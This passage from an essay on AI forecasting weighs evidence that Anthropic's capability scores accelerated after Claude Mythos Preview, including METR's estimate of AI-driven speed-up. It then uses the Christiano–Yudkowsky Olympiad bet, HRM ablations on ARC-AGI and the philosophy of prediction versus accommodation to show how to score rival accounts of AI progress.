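| Eighth model | 13.6 | 36.8 | 2.7 |

When the lines meet at the eighth model, the second line has only the ninth model left to fit, so it passes through that model's score exactly. The ninth model gained 9.2 points in three months, 3.4 from ordinary progress and 5.8 extra. The second line's slope is therefore 36.8 points a year. If the ninth model had come after two months and still scored 5.8 points above the first line, the ratio of the second slope to the first would be 3.6. The real gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was two months.

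An ordinary result can look like an acceleration when the second line has so little data. A ninth model 1.0 point above the line, three months after the eighth, would give a ratio of 1.3, while a model 1.0 point below the line would suggest a slowdown of about 30%. Epoch AI avoided the most extreme cases of this problem by not allowing a break in the first or last tenth of its dates.

The release date is another source of error. According to the system card, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Ordinary progress adds 1.6 points in six weeks, so if the early version was as good as the final one, dating the model from February would put it more than 7 points above the line.

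### The models that followed

We can only find out whether the slope has changed by waiting for more models. If Anthropic's rate had nearly doubled, its models would move away from the old line by about one point a month. That is too little to notice after a few weeks, but it would be hard to miss after six months.

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. It scored lower than Mythos Preview and only 1.0 point above the old line, a gap Anthropic considered within the normal error. Opus 4.7 was not a successor to Mythos Preview, though many readers took its score as a sign that progress had returned to its usual rate. Outsiders suspected that Mythos Preview was a larger model. If they were right, Opus 4.7's score shows that Anthropic's smaller models were still improving at the old rate.

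The public index covers the models after that. Between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4.6, nine models set a new high for Anthropic. A line fitted to their scores rises 14.0 points a year, close to the slope on Anthropic's own index. The scores are typically 1.3 points above or below this line. The table compares later models with this line and with the line Epoch AI fitted to the best reasoning models from all companies.

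| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Distance from Anthropic's earlier line | Distance from the industry's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | +0.1 | −3.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | +0.3 | −3.8 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | +4.6 | +0.5 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | +2.0 | −2.1 |

Two of these models are on Anthropic's old line, one is far above it and one is in between. Up to July, this looks more like a jump than a new slope, although four models are too few to be sure. Anthropic was also partly catching up. Its models had been below the industry's line for a year, and Fable 5 reached that line. The industry showed no new break, since nobody beat Fable 5 before Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September.

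Anthropic's public scores do suggest a faster rate when measured over a longer period. They rose 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025. From Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 they rose 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends with Opus 5, which didn't beat Fable 5, the ratio falls to 1.4.

Later estimates from inside Anthropic were higher. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5×, and that the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7×. An 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

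METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended between July and October.

The unreleased models are the best evidence so far that the rate changed. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, because their scores kept rising further above the old trend line.

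The comparison is fair only if METR dated all the models in the same way. Anthropic's older models are usually plotted by release date. If METR dated the unreleased ones by when training ended, they would appear weeks or months early and make the recent slope too steep. The interval is also too narrow if someone picked October 2025 after seeing the scores.

METR's overall judgement allows for a wider range, and it would not be surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3× or 3×. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The standstill after GPT-4 partly supports the second warning, although METR's main comparison starts only in March 2024.

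Public scores will eventually provide a check on METR's figure. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic's earlier trend line on the public index would reach about 166. A model that kept Fable 5's lead over that line would score about 170. If scores had instead grown 1.9 times as fast since Sonnet 4.5, the best Claude model would score about 178, above Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the whole industry. This check assumes that the public index speeds up as much as Anthropic's own index, and that Anthropic has released its best model by then.

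### Whether AI caused the acceleration

A slope can't show why progress sped up. Anthropic could have trained a larger model, found better data, hired more researchers or had more help from its own AI systems. The cause matters for a forecast because help from AI could compound, with each model making it easier to build the next, whereas a single improvement in the data would not.

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic accepted that the gains were above the earlier trend but attributed them mainly to "factors other than AI-accelerated R&D". It therefore concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold of compressing two years of progress into one. The slope ratios were as high as 4.3, so this conclusion depended heavily on Anthropic's explanation for the gains, and Anthropic did not publish enough detail for outsiders to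 check that explanation.

Anthropic also asked its staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, and the typical answer was about four times. In this informal poll, 130 volunteers chose from a fixed list of answers on Slack. The question gave 1.25× as an example, which may have influenced their answers. Anthropic did not expect quick reactions to produce reliable figures. Staff had also moved to different kinds of work as the models improved, which makes it hard to say what they would have achieved without AI.

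Even if each Anthropic researcher gets four times as much done, the company's models won't improve four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power. Anthropic thought that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40×, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that a 4× gain would speed up progress by about 1.75×.

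If the rate of progress is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to a fixed power, that power is about 0.40 on Greenblatt's estimate and about 0.19 on Anthropic's. On Anthropic's figures, a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by only 1.3×, so the disagreement about how productivity converts into progress matters as much as the survey itself.

Others thought the productivity gain was much smaller. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written just before the announcement, estimates that AI sped up research engineering by about 1.4× at the start of 2026, and by about 1.6× at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer choices and framing. METR's own research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

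By November, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, about 80% according to Infobae, though METR considered that number very uncertain. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, the rate without AI would have risen to about 1.2.

METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's compute was still growing, but the earlier trend would already reflect steady growth, so compute could have changed the trend's slope only by growing faster.

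The Indian Express reports that staff using the best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the estimate from a few months earlier. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. Raised to the two powers above, a 12× productivity gain would speed up progress by 1.6× or 2.7×, and METR's estimate from benchmark scores falls between them. The survey is therefore compatible with METR's conclusion but can't confirm it.

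METR and Anthropic may disagree less about Mythos Preview than these figures suggest. METR's 80% refers to October 2026, and METR thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025. AI could have contributed little to Mythos Preview but much more to the models that Anthropic's staff built with Mythos Preview's help. Opus 4.7 came out too early to show such an effect, because staff had been using Mythos Preview for only seven weeks by then.

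Not everyone at METR expected this result. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but says her colleagues did the investigation, thought Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic gave METR access to unreleased scores, computing data and about 15 interviews, but Anthropic could remove anything from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR was also willing to contradict Anthropic, concluding that the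 company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying that details of the cause were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

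## When one result favours one account of progress over another

METR's finding that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before counts against Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15× to 1.3×. It is much harder to say whether the finding favours Christiano or Yudkowsky, because a likelihood ratio requires a probability from each side, and neither of them said in their 2021 debate how likely such a speed-up was. They did both give a probability for one other event.

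### The Olympiad wager

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which high-school students have nine hours, over two days, to solve six hard problems. In February 2022, Christiano set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky about the contest in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal at that contest. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

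Yudkowsky and Christiano did not calculate their numbers. Yudkowsky said he would have to look into the question before going higher. Christiano started below 4% and raised his figure after reading past problems and checking the medal thresholds. He thought a program could solve most of the geometry problems without any real advance in AI, and four complete solutions are sometimes enough for gold, so a fairly weak system might win gold in a lucky year.

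Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, so a win would double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano called this one bit of credit. A bit is a unit for the weight of evidence, like Turing's deciban, but it uses logarithms to base 2:

- if an AI wins gold, log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky
- if no AI wins gold, log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 1/8 bit for Christiano

Both men expected no win, so an observer would have learned very little from a failure. One reader of the post put the chance of a win at 30%, and would have outscored Christiano by nearly two bits and Yudkowsky by almost one if the win happened. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky should publish a higher number in advance if he wanted more credit.

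In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the threshold for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), prediction markets had put a low probability on a gold medal that year. Both companies used general language models. Google's more specialized system had scored 28 the year before, with more time than the students get.

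The terms left some room for argument. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", which could include an AI built after that year's contest. Before the contest, Christiano said in the comments on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would judge only by that contest and count only an AI built before it. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI had tested its own model and had three former medalists grade the proofs.

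The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methods the developers had not disclosed in advance. He pointed out that students would do better if their team leader could submit the best of six attempts, or quietly withdraw a team that had failed. His warning matters most when comparing models. Christiano accepted that an AI had met the terms of the bet, so Yudkowsky won his bit.

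Two related results can't change the odds between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky gave no probability for either one. Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his rules is usually the sixth, and neither company's model solved the sixth problem in 2025. He also gave about a 20% chance of a bronze or silver medal, and Google's 2024 system reached silver.

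It is also unclear how much of the bit should count as evidence for Yudkowsky's account of AI progress. Christiano first wrote that anyone who had given the two men equal weight should now give Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter thought this far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that his version was unreasonable as advice, because he and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for only a few hours. If a careful forecaster had worked out that Christiano's account implied a probability of 11% and Yudkowsky's 13%, the win would favour Yudkowsky's by less than 1.2 to 1.

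### Counting the dull results

Christiano wrote that such updates are "slow going" and that he would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets. We can use the steady and jumpy accounts from earlier to estimate how big it would have to be. The steady account (T, for trend) gives each result a 10% chance of being a large jump, and the jumpy account (W, for wide) gives it a 30% chance. Each large jump is therefore 1.58 bits of evidence for W over T, and each ordinary result is 0.36 bits of evidence for T over W.

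| Jumps in ten results | Probability under T | Probability under W | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 3% | T by 12 to 1 |
| 1 | 39% | 12% | T by 3.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 19% | 23% | W by 1.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 6% | 27% | W by 4.6 to 1 |

Ten results can favour the wrong account. If T is right, there is a 26% chance of two or more jumps, which would favour W. If W is right, there is a 15% chance of one jump or none, which would favour T. On average, each result moves the odds towards the correct account by about 0.17 bits if T is correct and 0.22 bits if W is. Odds of 20 to 1 take 4.3 bits, so a forecaster would need about 26 independent results if T is correct and 20 if W is.

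The score also depends heavily on including results that get little attention. Suppose a benchmark had 40 new results in a few years and three of them were large jumps, each favouring W by 3 to 1. A reader who remembers only the jumps will multiply the three ratios and favour W by 27 to 1. The other 37 results favour T by about 11,000 to 1. All 40 together favour T by about 400 to 1, so leaving out the 37 smaller results reverses the conclusion.

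For this to work, the forecaster has to decide what counts as a jump, and which results belong to the series, before seeing the results. An even better method is to derive a full probability distribution over possible gains from each account. The forecaster can then score each account by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it implied for the observed gains, without needing a cut-off between jumps and ordinary results.

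### Which component produced the gain

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a research company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model. They reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Posts about the paper had more than 4 million views.

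Wang and colleagues credited the score to HRM's design, which they said was inspired by the brain. HRM has two connected modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details, which alternate until they reach an answer. If this hierarchy explained the score, HRM would be good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a new idea from a small group can overtake the methods that everyone else is improving.

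ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% when the benchmark's organizers tested it on hidden puzzles in August 2025, down from 41% on the public puzzles. They thought the drop was on the high side of normal, but not a sign that HRM had merely fitted the public puzzles, since its score could then have fallen to about 10% or less. HRM scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which they did not regard as meaningful progress.

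They then changed one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Result on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of not at all | 13 points higher |
| Train only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |
| Make up to 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

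The hierarchy therefore contributed little. Even the 5 points may overstate its value, because HRM used more computing power than the Transformer and nobody had tuned the Transformer's settings. Much of the score came from something the original paper barely discussed, an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back into it for revision. The loop helped mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds of revision did more than 15 points better even when it had to answer in one round.

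The other main factor was that HRM trained on the solved examples that come with each test puzzle, though not on the answers it had to give. It stored what it learned under each puzzle's identification number, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose number was not in its training data. ARC Prize compared this to an earlier method by Liao and Gu, which also learns from the test puzzles' examples without any previous training. It compared the outer loop to the Universal Transformer, an existing design.

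Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that they had tried giving the model the solved examples directly instead of an identification number. They said this worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but the numbers worked much better on the small ARC collection. ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments. The explanation is plausible, but it is a reason to use identification numbers, not a reason to use the hierarchy.

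A later system supports the ablations. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model kept the repeated revision but used a single network with about 7 million parameters. ARC Prize reports that it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly above what Wang and colleagues had reported for a model four times as large. If the two-module hierarchy had been essential, a model without it should have done worse.

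Revision does not explain all of that 45% either. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that having the model answer 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and take a majority vote added 10.75 points to its score. When the puzzle's identification number was blank or random, the model solved no puzzles. Still, many of the best entries in 2025 used revision, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of loop the defining theme of that year.

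Suppose a forecaster thought in June that a score of 41% was three times as likely if brain-inspired hierarchies are powerful as if they are not. In August she learns that an ordinary Transformer does almost as well, which she judges six times as likely if the hierarchies are not powerful as if they are. Together, the two results multiply her odds that the hierarchies are powerful by 3 × 1/6, or one half, so she should be slightly more sceptical than she was before the paper appeared. EfficientZero's ablations had a similar effect, because the most important component was very similar to one in an earlier system.

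### Whether the benchmark bears on the forecast

A gain may be real and come from the component an account credits, but on a task that has nothing to do with the forecast. Christiano raised this doubt about Atari in his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. He said that reaching EfficientZero's scores in two hours of play mostly requires learning to perceive the screen, and he saw no resemblance to how people learn the games or to anything of economic value. DeepMind had published only two blog posts about Atari in four years, and he took this as a sign that the company was losing interest too.

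Richard Ngo gave the best argument against Christiano. DeepMind believed that learning from less experience was an important step towards AGI, and that games were a good way to measure it. If Christiano expected smooth progress because people work directly on the important problems, then a leading company neglecting this one is evidence against his account. Christiano could reply that DeepMind had tried hard, but then the size of the jump would be more surprising. Ngo also doubted that DeepMind would have ignored the problem because it was unlike human learning, since most of its work on games was also unlike human learning.

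Christiano could answer that DeepMind may not have thought learning Atari games from two hours of play was important either. But no result can count against an account on which every available benchmark is irrelevant. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he looked for a test, he was told that the present world was too unlike the future one.

Christiano had a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's account. If a new idea could suddenly overtake all mainstream work on transformative AI, he asked, why wouldn't one overtake Google's work on translation? He wondered how the chance could be 50% for transformative AI and below 10% for translation. If translation was a bad comparison, he wanted examples of current fields more like transformative AI.

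A forecaster who is unsure whether a benchmark is relevant can reduce the weight of a result instead of throwing it out. Let r be the probability that the benchmark follows the same pattern as the field she wants to forecast. If it doesn't, suppose both accounts give a jump the same probability, q. The likelihood ratio for a jump is then

[r × P(jump | W) + (1 − r) × q] / [r × P(jump | T) + (1 − r) × q]

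With probabilities of 30% and 10%, q at 20% and r at one quarter, the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.3. An ordinary result on the same benchmark also favours T less, by a factor of 1.06 instead of 1.29. She has to use the same r for both kinds of result, or she will discount only the evidence she dislikes.

Christiano was more careful with the Olympiad. He wrote in advance that a win would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning an abrupt arrival of very powerful AI, from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he thought the outcome would provide little evidence for or against his claim that crowded fields improve gradually, because AI theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, few people had invested in it, and it had little economic importance.

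The way the AIs won complicates that list. They were general language models from two of the best-funded companies in the world, so their field was far more crowded than theorem proving had been in 2022. That fits Christiano's expectation that large mainstream efforts will produce the important results. But the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described his company's model as the work of a small team pursuing an idea few people had believed in, which sounds more like Yudkowsky's account. Google reached the same score with a somewhat different approach, so the OpenAI team's idea can't have been the only way to win.

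The medal is also poor evidence of a sudden jump. Between 2024 and 2025 the best AI score rose by 7 points, the value of one problem. Christiano lost because his 2022 forecast for mathematics was too low, and years of rapid but fairly smooth progress could have proved it wrong just as easily as one big leap.

### Several results with one cause

A new model sets records on five benchmarks, and each record is a jump to which W gave 30% and T gave 10%. A supporter of W might multiply 3 by itself five times and announce odds of 243 to 1. This would be right only if the five results were independent under each account. In general, the probabilities for the second result, E₂, have to take the first, E₁, into account:

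P(E₁ and E₂ | W) / P(E₁ and E₂ | T) = [P(E₁ | W) / P(E₁ | T)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, W) / P(E₂ | E₁, T)]

Suppose the company trained a much larger model, and the benchmarks measure similar skills. After the first jump, jumps on the other four are likely under both accounts. If each has a probability of 90% under W and 85% under T, each multiplies the odds in favour of W by only 1.06. All five records together favour W by 3.8 to 1, only slightly more than the first alone. The same reasoning applies to the many benchmark gains of Claude Mythos Preview.

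Results from different developers can also share a cause. Google's and OpenAI's models solved the same five Olympiad problems and failed the sixth. Both companies had used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length, so both benefited if the five problems happened to suit such models. The wager sensibly counted the two medals as one event. Likewise, the Tiny Recursive Model uses much of HRM's method and was scored on the same test, so the two scores are far from two independent successes for small networks.

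The same caution applies to judging forecasters by their record. In 2021, Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's Olympiad project, predicted that AI would score 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. Within a year, progress on MATH was far ahead of the forecasts. Anyone who already trusted cautious forecasters less because of MATH should lose less trust over the Olympiad than they otherwise would, because both mistakes came from underestimating how quickly language models would learn mathematics. Christiano cited this kind of overlap as one reason for an observer to update by less than a full bit.

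### Explanations made after the fact

Christiano gave his reasons for not being very surprised by EfficientZero after the result was out, and many people distrust such explanations on principle. Philosophers have argued about this for nearly two centuries. In their terms, a theory predicts a fact if nobody used the fact to build the theory, and accommodates it if somebody did. Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it.

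The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought a theory that correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by chance. Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later suggested that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, not the order of events, makes the theory more credible.

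A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why the order of prediction and result can still be useful to an outsider. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts heads for the next toss. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, also with heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person, who must have some way of knowing. We can't see the method, but the successful predictions are evidence that it works.

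Overfitting gives a more practical reason to care. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the noise in its data along with the real pattern, which makes its later predictions worse. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against this risk. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. Penny's success is no extra reason to believe her theory if Annie arrives at the same one. But if we can't see the theories or how the scientists built them, Penny's success suggests that she has not overfitted.

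A reader can count the adjustable quantities in Epoch AI's trend lines and penalize the extra ones, so it matters less that the researchers had already seen the data. Christiano's account is harder to inspect because it lets the probability of a jump depend on several facts about the field and the project, and he gave no formula for combining them. By weighting those facts differently, someone could explain almost any handful of jumps. Successful prediction therefore matters more for a verbal account like his or Yudkowsky's than for an equation.

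The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos argued against abandoning a theory at the first bad result. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters keep, and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The adjustments are acceptable as long as they lead to new predictions and some of those come true. Lakatos called a programme degenerating if its supporters only explained away failures.

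Christiano's core claim is that progress is gradual on problems that many people work on. The assumption that few people had worked hard on Atari 100k belongs to the protective belt around that claim. It is a respectable excuse by Lakatos's standard because it has further consequences that could turn out false. If it is true, jumps should become smaller as a benchmark attracts more teams, and DeepMind's internal history should show no large, failed attempt at the same problem.

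The excuse fails if the jump is the only evidence of neglect. The philosopher John Worrall holds that when people use a result to set an unspecified quantity in a theory, the result supports the completed theory only if they already have independent reasons to accept its core. If a forecaster concludes from EfficientZero's success that the field was neglected, she can't also count EfficientZero as evidence that neglected fields produce jumps. She needs a measure of neglect that doesn't depend on the result.

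Sometimes it is right to throw out a result after seeing it. In 1919, astronomers measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight, to test Einstein's theory of relativity. Two sets of measurements agreed with the theory and a third did not, but the astronomers discarded the third because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends this decision, since a warped mirror gives bad measurements whether Einstein was right or wrong. (Robert Hudson has questioned whether the evidence of damage was good enough.)

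Broken benchmark tests are the closest parallel in AI. An engineer can find that a test is faulty without knowing which account of progress its removal will favour. Excluding the test is fair if the engineer checks the problems that models solved as carefully as the ones they failed. The reviewers of SWE-bench Verified looked mainly at problems that one model had often failed, so they were more likely to find mistakes that had lowered scores than mistakes that had raised them.

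Finnur Dellsén has argued that data a theory was built to fit can sometimes be better evidence than data predicted in advance, because a person who has made a public prediction has a motive to manipulate the data until they fit. An AI company that promises a certain score and then runs the test itself has the same motive, so a forecaster should treat its success as weaker evidence than the same score from an outside evaluator.

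Christiano's list of what the Olympiad would not test is an example of a fair excuse. He published it more than three years before the result, when he thought he had a 92% chance of winning. If no AI had won gold, he could not have cited the outcome as proof that crowded fields improve gradually without contradicting his list.
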